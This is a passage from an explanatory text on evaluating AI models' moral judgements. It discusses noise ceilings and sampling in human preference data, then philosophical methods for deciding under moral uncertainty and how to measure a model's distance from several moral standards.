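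Some changes may therefore be reconsideration and others noise, and researchers can't tell which from the choices alone. A participant whose reasoning becomes simpler over five sessions may have worked out what they believe or may be tired. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or a combination. Researchers can still calculate the model's deviation separately for each session. Both studies probably understate how often people change their answers, because they left out participants who dropped out early or failed attention checks.

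### The noise ceiling

A model can't be expected to predict people's answers perfectly if people don't answer consistently. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could be expected to achieve against a given set of human answers. This ceiling depends on the information the model has, as illustrated by one of the divisive dilemmas from Boerstler and colleagues, where 63.2% of answers favoured one patient.

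| Prediction for one participant's answer | Expected to be right |
|---|---|
| Another participant's answer | 53% |
| The majority answer | 63% |
| The same participant's answer on another occasion | about 80% |
| The same participant's usual answer | 86% |

The first figure is the chance that two people pick the same patient, 0.632² + 0.368². The third figure is lower than the fourth because it compares two answers, either of which can differ from the usual one.

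A model that knows nothing about the participant can't be expected to score above 63% on this dilemma, so a score of 60% would be close to the ceiling. A model can exceed the rate at which two people agree by giving the majority answer, so that rate is not a ceiling. A model that has learned a participant's habits could reach about 86%, but less for people who often change their answers. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants with the least stable judgements than for those with the most stable ones.

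Many studies compare a model with the share of people who choose each option. The ceiling depends on how precisely the sample measures those shares. Researchers can estimate that precision by splitting the sample in half and comparing the halves. In this invented example, 20 people answer six dilemmas, and a random split puts ten in each half. The numbers are the shares of each half that choose the first option.

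| Dilemma | First half | Second half | All 20 people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.0 |

The correlation between the two halves is r = 0.77. The full sample is more reliable than either half because it has twice as many people. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates its reliability, which is the correlation we would expect with a second sample of 20 people:

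r_full = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.54 / 1.77 ≈ 0.87.

A second sample would have chance error of its own. A model that gave the true shares would have none, so its expected correlation with the full sample is higher:

ceiling = √r_full ≈ 0.93.

The model in the table has a correlation of 0.77 with the full sample, which is only about 83% of the ceiling of 0.93. The correlation between the halves is also 0.77, but this does not show that the model matches people as well as they match one another.

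The same split gives a floor for distributional gaps, which is the gap expected even from a perfect model. The two halves differ by 0.167 on average. A perfect model would differ from the full sample by half as much on average, or 0.083, because the gap between the halves comes from two noisy shares, each with twice the variance of the full sample's share. The model's gap is 0.183, so chance error from sampling 20 people explains only part of it.

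A real study needs many more dilemmas and should average the results over perhaps 1,000 random splits, each keeping all of one person's answers in the same half. If the model's shares come from sampled answers, they also contain chance error, which lowers the ceiling and raises the floor.

Sampling error can be negligible in large samples. The worldwide AMCE for age in the Moral Machine has a standard error of only 0.0008, but the smallest national samples are much less precise. If 101 people each complete one session, they answer about 200 dilemmas per character feature, and even a model that matched their country's preferences exactly would appear to be about 0.17 away from the sample on the six character features.

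### Who chose to take part?

Splitting a sample can't reveal a bias that both halves share. Moral Machine participants chose to visit a website about self-driving cars, and the Reddit commenters whom Russo and colleagues studied chose which conflicts to judge. A post may attract people who feel strongly about it. Later commenters may also have read earlier verdicts before writing their own. If so, 32 comments contain less information than 32 independent judgements, and the noise floor is higher than the usual formula gives.

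Reweighting can correct for some of the differences between a sample and the population. Suppose 80% of a sample is under 40 and 40% of them choose an option, compared with 60% of the older participants. The sample average is 44%. If half the population is under 40, reweighting raises the estimate to 50%. This works only for characteristics that the researcher has recorded, so it can't correct for an unrecorded interest in cars or in judging strangers. It also assumes that the participants in each age group answer like other people their age.

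A separate sample is a better check for self-selection. Bigman and Gray recruited American and British participants to resemble their national populations in age, gender and ethnicity. When these participants had to choose, their pattern of choices closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to have created the main preferences in those two countries, although it could still affect how strong those preferences are.

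### An average, a panel or several groups

Comparing a model with the average person gives a single distance, but the average may not match any real person's preferences. If half of a population has an AMCE of 0.7 for sparing the young and the other half has 0.3, a model with 0.5 matches the average exactly but differs from everyone by 0.2.

A panel is a fixed set of people who answer the same questions as the model. The researcher knows who they are, can offer them the same third option, and can ask them again later. Panels are usually small, which lowers the noise ceiling, and their results apply only to people like their members. Keswani and colleagues note that the lay participants in their study may decide differently from medical professionals, so someone testing a model for a hospital might recruit transplant doctors and patients as separate panels.

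The remaining choice is to report a distance for each of several groups. If there are G groups with preference vectors h_g and an average vector h̄, a model with vector m satisfies

(1/G) Σ |m − h_g|² = |m − h̄|² + (1/G) Σ |h_g − h̄|².

The left side is the model's average squared distance from the groups. The first term on the right is the model's squared distance from the groups' average, and the second is the spread between the groups, which no model can reduce. In the example with AMCEs of 0.7 and 0.3, the spread is 0.04. A model with 0.5 has an average squared distance of 0.04, all of it due to this spread. A model with 0.7 matches one group but is 0.4 from the other, so its average squared distance is 0.08.

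The formula counts every group equally, whatever its size. Weighting groups by population lets the largest ones dominate, while reporting the greatest distance highlights the group whose preferences the model matches least. Researchers should also correct for estimation error before ranking the groups by distance. Otherwise, a group could appear furthest from the model only because it had the fewest respondents.

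## What can be done when it is uncertain which moral view is right?

Measuring a model's distance from several groups of people does not show which group's moral preferences are right, if any are. To judge that, a researcher needs a moral standard, such as the utilitarian view that the best act produces the most total welfare. But the researcher may be unsure which standard is correct. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose an action despite this uncertainty, and similar methods can combine a model's deviations from several standards.

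### Credence and choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, start from a person's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in each moral theory. They argue that people should rarely be almost certain of one theory, because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree, and people are generally overconfident. On factual questions, people who claim to be 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time.

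Each theory also assigns every option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The example below uses the book's values but changes the credences, which were equal in the book.

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

The expected choiceworthiness of an option is its average value across the theories, weighted by credence:

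EC(X) = Σ credence in theory i × value of X under theory i.

This gives A an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, B 41.4 and C 40. B scores highest because it is close to the best option under both theories, even though it is not the best under either.

MacAskill and colleagues defend this method by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts, for which decision theorists usually recommend maximising an expected value. One objection is that moral truths could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to assign them probabilities. They reply that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th decimal digit of π can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

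Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, deny that a person's moral uncertainty affects what they ought to do. Against this, MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally, and who thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter morally. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so ordering the foie gras seems to be a mistake whichever view is true. This case can be settled without numbers, but most choices under moral uncertainty are harder because each option is better under some theories and worse under others.

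### Following the most credible theory

A simpler method is to follow the theory with the highest credence. In the example this is theory 1, so the choice is A. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this method gives consistent choices over time and never requires comparing values between theories.

It also ignores how much is at stake. Under theory 1, A is only slightly better than B, while under theory 2 it is by far the worst option. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor who is evenly divided over whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible under one view and extremely wrong under the other, and the third is slightly wrong under both. The third seems the sensible choice, but no method that follows a single theory could select it.

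The result can also depend on how a person counts theories. Suppose theory 1 has two versions that agree completely about A, B and C, each with a credence of 0.3. Theory 2 is now the favourite, with a credence of 0.4, so the choice changes from A to C, even though the person still has a credence of 0.6 that A is best. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't change, because the two versions together contribute the same amount as theory 1 did.

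Gustafsson and Torpman respond that two theories count as versions of the same theory only if the person is certain they will never face a situation where the two require different actions. MacAskill and colleagues object that this divides most moral views into a huge number of theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If the second credence is spread evenly over 98 versions that differ slightly in this extra weight, each gets 0.01, so utilitarianism is the favourite theory and the person must follow it even when it conflicts with all 98 versions.

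Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the counting problem, but it still selects A and ignores the stakes. Gustafsson himself later argued in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) that following the favourite theory sometimes requires a series of choices with a lower expected moral value than the opposite choices would have.

### Comparing units between theories

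Expected choiceworthiness depends on the theories' units. Each theory's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with the utilities of two respondents. Adding 50 to all of theory 1's values raises every option's expected choiceworthiness by 30, which leaves their order unchanged. But if we multiply theory 1's values by 100, the expected values become 600 for A, 576 for B and 40 for C, so A becomes the best choice even though theory 1's ranking and the relative sizes of its gaps stay the same.

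More generally, if we multiply theory 1's values by k, the expected values are 6k for A, 5.4k + 36 for B, and 40 for C. C is best if k is below 0.74, B is best between 0.74 and 60, and A is best above 60. Someone who can't find the correct k but is confident it lies between 1 and 50 can still conclude that B is best.

MacAskill and colleagues show that basing a common unit on a judgement the theories share gives contradictory results. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree, for example, that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one such person might serve as the unit. Suppose each person will gain nine more years of life, and a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length.

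| Age now | Utilitarian value of nine more years | Prioritarian value | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 − 16 = 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 73 − 64 = 9 | √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 | about 17 |

The exchange rate nearly doubles with the ages of the people saved, so the shared judgement doesn't establish a common unit. Two theories can therefore agree about many cases without providing such a unit, though one may still exist.

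### When a small credence decides everything

Even if the units are known, a theory with very high stakes can dominate the calculation. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this problem fanaticism. They imagine a theory under which killing any animal, even a tiny insect by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who thinks this theory is extremely unlikely might still have to organise their life around it.

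Suppose we add a third theory to our example, with a credence of 0.001 taken proportionally from the other two. Under this theory, C has a choiceworthiness of 100,000, and A and B have zero. C's expected choiceworthiness then rises from 40 to about 140, far above B's 41.

The line between reasonable caution and fanaticism is hard to draw. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to fight extreme poverty. They estimate that if the argument is sound, failing to give $3,200, roughly the cost of saving a child's life, is at least ten times as bad as giving it would be if the argument is mistaken. A credence of 0.1 in Singer's conclusion is then enough to make giving the better choice. Many people would think that credence too high to ignore but a credence of 0.001 in a theory about insects too low to act on, yet expected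 choiceworthiness treats both cases the same way.

### Giving each theory an equal say

If two theories have no common unit, one approach is to choose units that give them equal influence at equal credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. In the example, the values for A, B and C become 1, 0.9 and 0 under theory 1, and 0, 0.9 and 1 under theory 2. The expected values are 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.4 for C, so this method chooses B.

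*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues for equalising the variance instead. To do this, we subtract a theory's mean value from each of its values and divide the result by the theory's standard deviation, which is 4.5 for theory 1 and 45 for theory 2.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
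| A | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.52 |

B wins again. The case for variance starts from a theory that considers all options equally good. Such a theory can never affect a choice, so a theory's influence can be measured by its distance from this kind of indifference. If the theory gives n options the values v₁ to vₙ, its distance from a theory that gives every option the value c is

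√[(v₁ − c)² + … + (vₙ − c)²].

The distance is smallest when c is the mean of the values, where it equals the standard deviation times √n. All the theories evaluate the same n options, so putting them at the same distance from indifference gives them the same standard deviation, and therefore the same variance.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a second argument for the same result. In this argument, a theory's influence is measured by how much a tiny increase in its credence would improve the final choice under that theory, starting from complete uncertainty about the other credences. Only equal variance makes this improvement the same for every theory.

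In our example, equalising ranges and equalising variances have the same effect, because theory 2's values are theory 1's in reverse order, multiplied by ten. The methods give different results when theories distribute their values differently. Suppose there are 100 options. One theory values half of them at 0 and half at 1, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Another values one option at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.07. Both theories have the same range, but equalising their variances makes the second theory's range about seven times as wide as the first's.

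MacAskill and colleagues think Lockhart's method gives theories of the first kind too much influence. In their example, a woman has a credence of 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying and 0.99 in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. If we equalise the ranges over all possible options, lying is as bad under the ban as that outcome is under the utilitarian theory. She then must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million.

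Equalising variance also limits fanaticism. The third theory in our example, under which C has a value of 100,000, would have the same variance as the others, so with a credence of 0.001 it would have almost no effect on the result. But MacAskill and colleagues recommend this method only for theories that have no common unit. If a common unit exists and the stakes really are higher under one theory, equalising the variances discards that information, so the method isn't a general solution to fanaticism.

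### How an unchosen option can change the choice

Both methods of equalising depend on which options are available. Suppose a fourth option, D, has a value of 9 under theory 1 and −2,000 under theory 2. D is no better than B under theory 1 and far worse under theory 2, so nobody should choose it over B. But adding D raises theory 2's standard deviation from 45 to 894 and slightly lowers theory 1's to 4.1. Equalising the variances now means multiplying theory 1's values by about 220, which is above the threshold of 60, so the choice changes from B to A.

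One remedy is to calculate the variance over every conceivable option instead of only the available ones. Adding D would then change nothing, because the calculation would already include it. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this remedy because nobody could carry out the calculation, and they accept that an unchosen option can affect the choice. A forum post about related work, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, states that the problem is unavoidable for a wide class of methods. If a method never selects an option that is worse than another according to every theory, and doesn't let a single theory decide everything, its choice must sometimes depend on irrelevant options.

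### Theories that only rank options

Some theories rank options without assigning distances between them, so they have no variance to equalise. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Kant's ethics is plausibly one of these. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but doesn't specify whether the first gap is larger than the second.

They recommend the Borda rule for such theories, a voting method that treats each theory as a voter and weights its vote by its credence. Under each theory, an option scores one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. In the example, A scores 2 under theory 1 and −2 under theory 2, so its weighted score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. B scores 0 and C scores −0.4, so the rule selects A. The rule can't reflect that B is nearly as good as A under theory 1 and far better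 under theory 2. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reject it for theories that do specify how much better one option is than another.

The Borda rule still uses more information than following the favourite theory. Suppose a judge is almost sure that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
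|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A theory based on duties | 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Under the favourite theory, she should convict a man she believes innocent, although the other two theories rank conviction last. A retrial ranks first or second under all three theories and has a weighted Borda score of 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

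Many voting experts prefer methods that choose the option that would beat every other in a two-way vote, if there is one. In the judge's case, this is also the retrial. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that when the voters are theories, all such methods share a defect in which new evidence for a theory can lead to a choice that is worse by that theory's standard. In one of their examples, a military commander's credence in a theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4 while her other credences shrink in proportion. Under one of these methods, her best choice then changes to an option that ranks lower under that theory. The Borda rule does not have this defect.

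The Borda rule is also flawed, because its result can change with how the options are counted. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a runaway train, where a person can do nothing, flick a switch to divert the train, or push a man onto the track. With the credences they chose, flicking the switch scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.4. If flicking the switch left and flicking it right count as two options, each scores 0.5, but doing nothing rises to 0.6 and wins.

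Their solution is to give each option a size. The two ways of flicking the switch share the size of the original option, so splitting that option changes nothing. The same correction works for variance, which also changes when an option is counted twice. But someone still has to decide how large each option is. A researcher who evaluates a model on a set of dilemmas faces the same decision, because including many near-copies of one dilemma gives it extra weight.

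### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) sketched a different approach, in which moral theories send delegates to an imaginary parliament. He presented it as a metaphor that seemed roughly right, not as an exact method. Newberry and Ord develop it further. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. The option with the most votes wins, but during the negotiations the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes.

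This imaginary lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. In the example, theory 1 has 60 delegates and theory 2 has 40. If they can't agree, theory 1's delegates vote for A and theory 2's vote for C, and they expect A to win with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on theory 1's scale, where B is worth 9, and 40 on theory 2's scale, where B is worth 90. Both groups therefore prefer B to the lottery and can agree to vote for it. If they expected an ordinary majority vote, the 60 delegates could choose A.

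The delegates compare B with the lottery only on their own theory's scale, so no common unit is needed. Multiplying theory 1's values by 100 changes 6 and 9 to 600 and 900, but B is still preferable. A theory also gets no extra delegates for assigning higher stakes, which limits fanaticism.

Newberry and Ord argue that expected choiceworthiness tends to select extreme options rather than compromises. Suppose B were worth only 7 under theory 1 and 50 under theory 2. Both groups of delegates would still prefer B to the lottery, but expected choiceworthiness would select it only if the multiplier k for theory 1's values were between about 4.8 and 11.1, a much narrower range than before.

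The methods can disagree even in everyday cases. Newberry and Ord describe a woman choosing her dinner who has credence in four moral views. Her favourite view, with a credence of 0.4, permits only the pork pie. The linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 0.5. The lentil curry is only 0.3 likely to be permissible, but it isn't seriously wrong on any of the views. Newberry and Ord think that both the parliament and expected choiceworthiness would probably select the curry, though they acknowledge that the case lacks the detail for a formal calculation.

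The parliament's main weakness is that its choices can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, if three equally credible theories rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Considering decisions separately can also lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. Combining all of a person's decisions into a single negotiation would prevent this, but Newberry and Ord concede that it would be too complex to guide decisions in practice.

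The outcome also depends on negotiation rules that they leave open. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, study the idea with the mathematics of bargaining. In its simplest form, a standard bargaining rule selects the agreement with the largest product of the theories' gains, where each gain is measured against what happens if the theories fail to agree. Changing the unit in which one theory measures value multiplies all these products by the same number, so the selected agreement stays the same.

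### Measuring deviation from several standards

A researcher can apply these ideas by measuring how far a model is from each moral theory. The simplest measure compares the model's choices with those the theory recommends. Theory 1 recommends A and theory 2 recommends C, so a model that always chooses B is at the maximum total variation distance, 1, from both. B therefore looks like the worst possible behaviour, although it is close to the best under either theory.

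We can instead measure how much choiceworthiness the model loses. For each theory, we subtract the value of the model's choice from the value of the best option, then divide by the range of the theory's values. Like regret for reward functions, this loss reflects how bad an error is.

| The model always chooses | Distance from theory 1 | Distance from theory 2 | Average distance by credence | Loss under theory 1 | Loss under theory 2 | Average loss by credence |
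|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The two measures put the model that chooses B at opposite ends of the ranking. Loss is more informative when a theory supplies values for every option, but it again depends on the units of each theory's values. Dividing by the range is Lockhart's method, and other scales can change the result. Without any scaling, the average losses are 40 for A, 4.6 for B and 6 for C. If we multiply theory 1's values by 100, the average losses become 40, 64 and 600, and the model that chooses A has the smallest loss instead of the one that chooses B.

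Other standards specify only a set of preferences, so a researcher can calculate a model's distance from each one. In the Moral Machine, for example, one standard might be the average human preferences. Another might keep the human AMCEs for species, number, law, place and intervention but set those for age, gender, fitness and social status to zero, so that these personal features don't count. Based on the approximate human values, the two standards are about 0.63 apart. A model that matched people exactly would be that far from the more impartial standard, which is nearly as far as a typical model with 1,000 billion parameters is from people (0.71).

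The invented example below compares three models with two standards that are 1 apart. Standard 1 has a credence of 0.6 and standard 2 has 0.4.

| Model | Distance from standard 1 | Distance from standard 2 | Average distance | Average squared distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.42** | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | **0.24** | 0.6 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.5** |

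A different model comes first in each of the last three columns, as the bold figures show. P has the lowest average distance because, with only two standards, the average is always lowest for a model that copies the more credible one. If a is a model's distance from the more credible standard and b is its distance from the other, a + b is at least 1, the distance between the standards. The average, 0.6a + 0.4b, is therefore at least 0.4 + 0.2a, which is smallest when a is zero. Although the average counts both standards, it rewards the same behaviour as following the favourite theory.

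Squaring the distances penalises large deviations more heavily, so the ideal model is at the credence-weighted average of the two standards. Q is at this point, 0.4 of the way from standard 1 to standard 2. Ranking models by their greatest distance from either standard favours the midpoint, whatever the credences are. This suits a researcher who wants to avoid a serious deviation from any plausible standard, but it counts a standard with a credence of 0.001 as much as one with 0.6. The researcher therefore has to decide which standards are plausible enough to include, and that decision can determine the ranking.

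The credences are also open to dispute. The formulas are the same as those for averaging over several reference groups, but a credence is not the share of people who hold a view. If 60% of a sample endorses a theory, the theory doesn't necessarily have a 60% probability of being correct. Disagreement among thoughtful people is a reason to be less certain, as MacAskill and colleagues argue, but it doesn't determine what the credences should be.

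Researchers can report each model's distance from each standard and the credences at which the ranking changes. Readers can then rank the models using their own credences, and researchers don't have to defend one set. By average squared distance, P is the closest of the three models if the credence in standard 1 is above 0.75, Q if it is between 0.55 and 0.75, and R if it is below 0.55.
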